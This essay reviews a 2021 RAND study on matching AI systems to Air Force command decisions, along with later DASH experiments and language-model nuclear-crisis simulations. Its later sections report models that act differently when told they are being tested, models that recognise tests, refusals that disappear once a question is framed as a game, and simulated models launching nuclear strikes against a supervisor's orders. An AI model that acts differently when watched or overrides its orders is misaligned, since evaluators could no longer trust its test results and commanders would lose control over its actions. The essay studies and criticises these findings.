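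In a mixed equilibrium, both of Blue's plans have the same expected value against Red's mixture, so the percentages don't mean that one plan is twice as good as the other. A commander might still reasonably question the advice. Blue's more likely plan never mobilises a recovery team and ends by securing the equipment, although the crew is worth four times as much. Red usually creates a no-fly zone despite its private assurance. The program treats Red as perfectly rational. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest modelling an adversary who makes mistakes instead.

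The program's advice also depends on details of the model that a commander might never notice. When the team took away Red's resources and lifted the limits on Blue's, the program divided its choice equally among three plans, all of which ended with securing the equipment. When the team then stopped counting Red's inaction as an influence on events, the program recommended a single plan, to mobilise recovery teams and resupply the crew.

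The case for the system is that a hurried staff can consider only a few plans, while the program can compare hundreds. But someone still has to supply all the numbers, which takes time. The team evaluated the system using the suitability score, rather than comparing the program's plans with those of human planners or with past rescues. The score was 192 for the expert and program together and 138 for the expert alone. A higher assuredness rating accounts for 30 of the 54 points' difference, but the team does not explain that higher rating in its discussion. The team says the combined system is more robust, but it gave both options the same robustness rating.

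### Three kinds of measure

A plan's value and a program's running time are only part of what the Air Force would need to know before adopting a system. Walsh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measure, which they illustrate with air attack planning:

- Measures of performance cover whether the system behaves as intended. Examples are the time it takes to produce a plan and the percentage of invalid assignments.
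- Measures of effectiveness cover whether it improves command and the results of missions. Examples are the percentage of targets destroyed and the time the staff needs for the whole planning process.
- Measures of suitability cover whether the Air Force can support and deploy it. Examples are how well it works with existing software and whether trained people are available to fix errors.

Effectiveness is the hardest to measure, because a good decision can still end badly if the weather changes or the enemy does something unforeseeable. The team therefore recommends using simulations to check whether a decision would also have been good under other conditions.

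To find out what AI developers measure in practice, the team collected 241 metrics from 30 programs, dated 2014 to 2020, at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. Most of the metrics measured performance, especially accuracy. Soundness and optimality together made up 62 percent of the performance measures, while robustness made up 10 percent. The expert panel had ranked the capabilities in almost the opposite order, with robustness first and soundness and optimality last.

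Walsh and colleagues offer two explanations for the imbalance. Academic researchers traditionally compare systems by their accuracy, and developers usually show that a system works in a few cases before they test it in many. The second suggests that some of the imbalance is normal for early research. The percentages also exaggerate it somewhat, because a single program can list several measures of accuracy. A third of the programs had at least one measure of robustness, compared with about half for soundness and for optimality. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the two team members who sorted the metrics into categories disagreed widely at first.

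The imbalance still matters if it continues as a system approaches use. An accurate planner does not help if it solves the wrong problem or if staff cannot connect it to their other software. The team also found that developers paid too little attention to data quality and that the Department of Defense lacked realistic environments for testing effectiveness and suitability.

### Conclusions and recommendations

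The study ends with four conclusions and a set of recommendations. The summary lists seven and the final chapter lists eight, because the summary combines choosing measures and carrying out the assessment into one recommendation. The table follows the final chapter.

| Conclusion | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Command processes are very different from many of the games used to develop and demonstrate AI | 1. Use the study's method to find out where existing test environments resemble command tasks. 2. Develop new ones that resemble them more closely. |
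| Command needs different AI systems from those optimised for games | 3. Invest in capabilities that many command processes need and current systems lack, such as robustness and assuredness. 4. Compare candidate systems with particular processes before deciding which to develop. |
| Evaluating AI for command requires new guidance, infrastructure and metrics | 5. Develop metrics for more than soundness and optimality. 6. Choose measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability for each process. 7. Assess systems comprehensively against them. |
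| Command problems need hybrid approaches | 8. Identify, reuse and combine algorithms that supply the critical capabilities. |

The advice to build better test environments and measure more than accuracy is sound whether or not the suitability score works. Following recommendations 1, 3, 4 and 6, however, would mean using the study's own method, which the team had not validated. The evidence for hybrids is also weaker than the fourth conclusion implies. Only the StarCraft II experiment measured a hybrid doing better than one of its parts, and the other two case studies relied on the suitability score.

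Walsh and colleagues also suggest an interim step outside their numbered recommendations. The Air Force could start with command processes that have fewer of the ten difficult characteristics, or it could use AI only for suitable subtasks and leave the rest to people. The first option makes sense only with a stricter cutoff for counting a characteristic as present, which would favour Tomahawk planning. The second seems more promising because some subtasks are much better defined than others. For example, scheduling aircraft for a ranked list of missions is much better defined than deciding what an air campaign should achieve.

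Walsh and colleagues extend all their conclusions and recommendations to AI across the Department of Defense. Their method may well be general enough for this, but their ratings are less general because they cover only command processes. A task such as predicting when a vehicle will need repair could have plenty of data and much lower stakes.

### What happened to the advice

Little is documented about what the Air Force did with this advice. It tested AI planning tools in 2025 and 2026, but no documented link connects those trials to the study's method. Later RAND researchers studied the same questions and reached partly similar answers, though they do not mention the 2021 method in their report summaries.

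In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2024), Scholl, Briggs and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation for planning routes through enemy air defences. Reinforcement learning typically did worse, as one would expect on a well-defined problem, but it could respond better when the situation changed. This complicates the 2021 ratings, in which learning systems scored lower on robustness than the others. An optimiser may be dependable on the problem it was given but leave staff with an outdated plan when a new missile battery appears. Scholl and colleagues recommend using reinforcement learning to suggest an immediate change of route, which gives operators time to work out a better one by their usual methods. The air attack hybrid divides the work in a similar way.

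*Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a study of reinforcement learning for operational-level command, also repeats the suggestion to start small. It advises the Department of Defense to consider narrow AI for smaller problems before attempting broad applications. It warns that larger applications need more training data, and that people are unlikely to trust a system whose decisions they cannot evaluate.

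Lance Menthe, one of the lead authors in 2021, later worked on *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the Air Force could use AI to make sense of intelligence. The researchers found that expert systems, an older form of AI, were still useful. They also argued that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors.

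## What can go wrong when AI does not fit a command decision

Walsh and colleagues wrote the 2021 study to help the Air Force choose AI systems that fit its problems, not to predict accidents. But a system that lacks a capability its problem requires will probably fail sooner or later, and in command such failures can kill people. The study's ratings imply four hazards in particular: an adversary who does something new, data that don't cover the problem, a tempo that leaves no time for checks, and high stakes combined with a system that nobody can verify.

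Since 2025, Air Force trials and experiments with large language models have produced some evidence on each. Most of it concerns AI that advises people, which is how the Air Force says it wants to use these tools.

### An adversary who does something new

An enemy can add to the clutter and missing information that commanders already face, and the study's learning systems rated poorly for robustness. A system may learn an enemy's habits and keep predicting them after the enemy has changed them. A commander who trusts the forecast may then leave a base undefended or send aircraft towards unexpected defences.

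Payne (2026) reports something similar in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of simulated nuclear crises. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no deadline and lost all of them, but when a game had a fixed last turn, it escalated much further and won 75 percent of the time. In one such game, Claude Sonnet 4 was well ahead on the eleventh turn of twelve and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini 3 Flash lost two games after similar misjudgements. In one, it identified the possibility that its opponent's bluffs might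 hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

The models forecast fairly well on ordinary turns. In the games without deadlines, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder of actions that runs up to 1,000. A developer who tested it only on those games would have thought it a good forecaster without learning how it would do under a deadline.

Payne points out that people make this mistake too, and the sample of 21 games is small. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. There is even less evidence on jamming and planted data. Payne's players could see what their opponent had done, but not why, and the 2021 noisy-sensor experiment had no enemy.

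### Data that don't cover the problem

A shortage of data can cause a less obvious failure, in which the system produces a plan that looks complete but leaves out something its developers never gave it. The crew then discovers the omission only when they are over the target.

The most relevant evidence comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, which began in 2025. Each lasts about two weeks and covers a small part of battle management, the work of directing forces during an operation. The task in DASH 2, held in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, then built tools for them. A final demonstration compared crews with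 and without the tools.

That September, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's own results. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH linked three tools in a chain. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third produced courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

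| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools, or people using them | Validity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Tools about as accurate as people; about 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% for people; 97% for the best tool |
| MASH | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | No figures; analysis still under way |

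Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project and is the source of the DASH 2 times, also told reporters that some of the machines' plans were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a tool that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that most of the errors in DASH 2 were subtle ones like this. Such errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, and a single change did raise the validity of one company's tool from about 70 percent to more than 90.

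The simulation in DASH 3 could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, as events such as airfield closures. The much better score in DASH 3 therefore does not show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

Human preparation also contributed a lot to the 97 percent. The humans and the machines all received about 20 pages of documents in advance, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explains that the company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever the data changed. An officer who took part in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop, in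 *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force needed to organise its data better.

### No time to check

If a staff has no time to read the plans it approves, a bad plan reaches the crews sooner than it would have under the old process.

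DASH 2 shows how quickly checking solutions could become the bottleneck. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That left about three minutes per problem to consider about 300 solutions. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a crew could look at just the top few, but it would then rely heavily on the ranking.

Suppose that checking a plan takes one minute, while people needed about five minutes to write one. Checking all ten plans from a tool would take ten minutes and use up most of the time saved. If the staff checked only the best three, it would take three minutes, still far less than the 16 minutes people needed to write three.

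Results are harder to check when tools are chained together. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 91 percent of the time. If each is right 90 percent of the time, the chain is right 73 percent of the time. An early error can also be hard to see at the end, since a plan to strike the wrong object may be sound in every other way. A fully automated chain would be much longer, because producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. People can stop an error from spreading by checking between steps, but each check takes time.

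Time pressure may also change the advice itself. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 17 percent of cases without deadlines and in every case with them. The deadline was the point in the game after which a losing side could no longer recover, and it did not limit the models' computing time. If AI advisers behaved like this in real use, their advice would become most extreme when the staff had the least time to question it.

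### High stakes and a system nobody can verify

All the learning systems in the study lacked assuredness. More testing helps only if a system behaves in use as it did in the test. Otherwise, a staff may adopt a system that tested well and get worse advice from it in a real crisis, when one bad recommendation could widen a war.

Language models can give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight language models on 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models advised a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

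The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers on escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. All five answers matched for 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes the models' answers partly random, but commercial chatbots vary in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

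The country the models advised affected their answers more than sentences urging them to consider a nuclear strike. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Half of the requests included an extra sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had the most influence on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while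 civilian casualties had the most influence on the ratings of 12 models with it.

Chupilkin does not take this as evidence of deception, and his sentence was unusually blunt. An air force could add the same sentence to every real request, but that would hardly count as assurance. Some models also don't need such a hint. Chupilkin cites 2024 research by Laine and colleagues, who found that language models can recognise whether a prompt looks more like a test than real use. A model may detect this and still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can't assume so.

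*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The paper cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's orders.

### How much the crisis simulations prove

The results of these simulations depend heavily on their design. Jensen and colleagues found nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, while Payne's models used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. Part of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, rather than single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference must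 come from the models, the scenarios and the way each side responds to the other.

The options offered to a model also affect its answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 19 percent of answers on escalation and 39 percent in the other areas. On arms control, every answer that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. So some of the models' apparent refusals to cooperate occurred because the list left out the answer they would otherwise have given. Payne offered a much wider range of options, including eight that conceded something to the other side, but no model ever chose one.

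Calling the exercise a game also changes which questions models will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a conflict between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Their moves may therefore reflect how models play games more than how they would advise a commander. But refusals are a weak safeguard if rewording the question removes them.

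Few of these experiments compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human baseline, so it is unclear whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The models in that study are now old.

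A further objection is that the behaviour of model agents reflects their training data and instructions, so experiments on them cannot replace experiments on people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own method. This is a good objection to using models to predict what human leaders would do, but it is weaker when researchers are studying how an AI adviser would behave, because then the model's behaviour is what they want to measure. Models' behaviour may also influence people's. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports a senior Air Force official's view that AI will transform military wargames. If model players escalate too readily, officers who train against them may learn to expect the same from real opponents.

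The more realistic concern is that language models will influence the assessments and options that leaders see, not that governments will let them launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to launch.

### Which of the 2021 ratings still hold

Walsh and colleagues did not rate any language models, and some of their ratings for learning systems would be too low for today's agents. The clearest case is data efficiency, on which the learning systems averaged 0.8, mostly because each needed a great deal of practice at its own task. A language model needs vast amounts of text for its general training, but it can then take on a new task from a short briefing. The tools in DASH 3 worked from about 20 pages, and the Air Force's concern about hallucinations suggests that at least some of them used language models.

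Today's systems also seem less limited to problems they have practised. In DASH 3, the scenario and data were new to both the tools and the crews, yet nearly all of the best tool's plans were valid. But that tool relied on carefully prepared data, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle an enemy's deception.

The 2021 average of 0.5 for explainability needs partial revision. In DASH 2, the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made crews more confident, but such reasons may be wrong. Chupilkin notes that earlier research found models' explanations can leave out cues that affected their answers. An officer who reads a fluent explanation may trust a plan more than he should. The DASH results vary too much to support a single new rating for soundness, on which the learning systems averaged 1.8. Even 97 percent falls short of a conventional planner that checks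 every plan against its rules on fuel and range, though that planner can still be wrong if its rules are.

The case for raising the robustness score is mixed. The best tools can handle unfamiliar problems, but language models can give different advice when asked the same question again. Assuredness has changed least. Trials like DASH provide some evidence that a tool works, which might justify a 1 instead of a 0. But that evidence is weaker for models that can detect when they are being tested, and no other kind has replaced it yet.

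### The case for faster adoption

Doing without AI can also be risky. In DASH 3, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and fewer than half of those were valid. A commander who rejected the best tool because of its 3 percent error rate would have had to rely on people, whose error rate was 52 percent.

The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, picked out after the event, whereas the 48 percent is for the people as a group. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

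But war also confronts tired people with problems they have not trained for. Ohlund observed that people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a later experiment, in 2026, in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The researchers concluded that a well-designed tool can free up an operator's attention, but Henley gives no error rates. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Hinote, a retired Air Force general, calls the complexity of present-day command unprecedented. Walsh and colleagues also expected AI to help staffs decide faster and handle more data.

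Delay can also cause casualties, since a missile launcher may move or fire before anyone has approved a strike on it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the combat operation Epic Fury (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). His statement alone doesn't show how many aircraft would have survived without the tool, but he has more direct experience of such tools in combat than the designers of any simulation. Distrust can do harm too. In an earlier DARPA trial, a pilot who was convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him switched it off before it could help.

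An average error rate is not enough to judge an AI tool, because machine errors may be more alike than human ones. Ten command posts using the same tool may all fail to account for cloud cover on the same day, whereas ten human planners will make different mistakes. An enemy who discovers such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

A staff can use AI to plan faster and still check the plan. If it used to spend 19 minutes on a plan, it could have a tool draft one in a minute, spend ten minutes looking for faults, and still finish early. But commanders may not use the time this way. They could also use it to strike sooner, and an opponent with similar tools will push them to do so.
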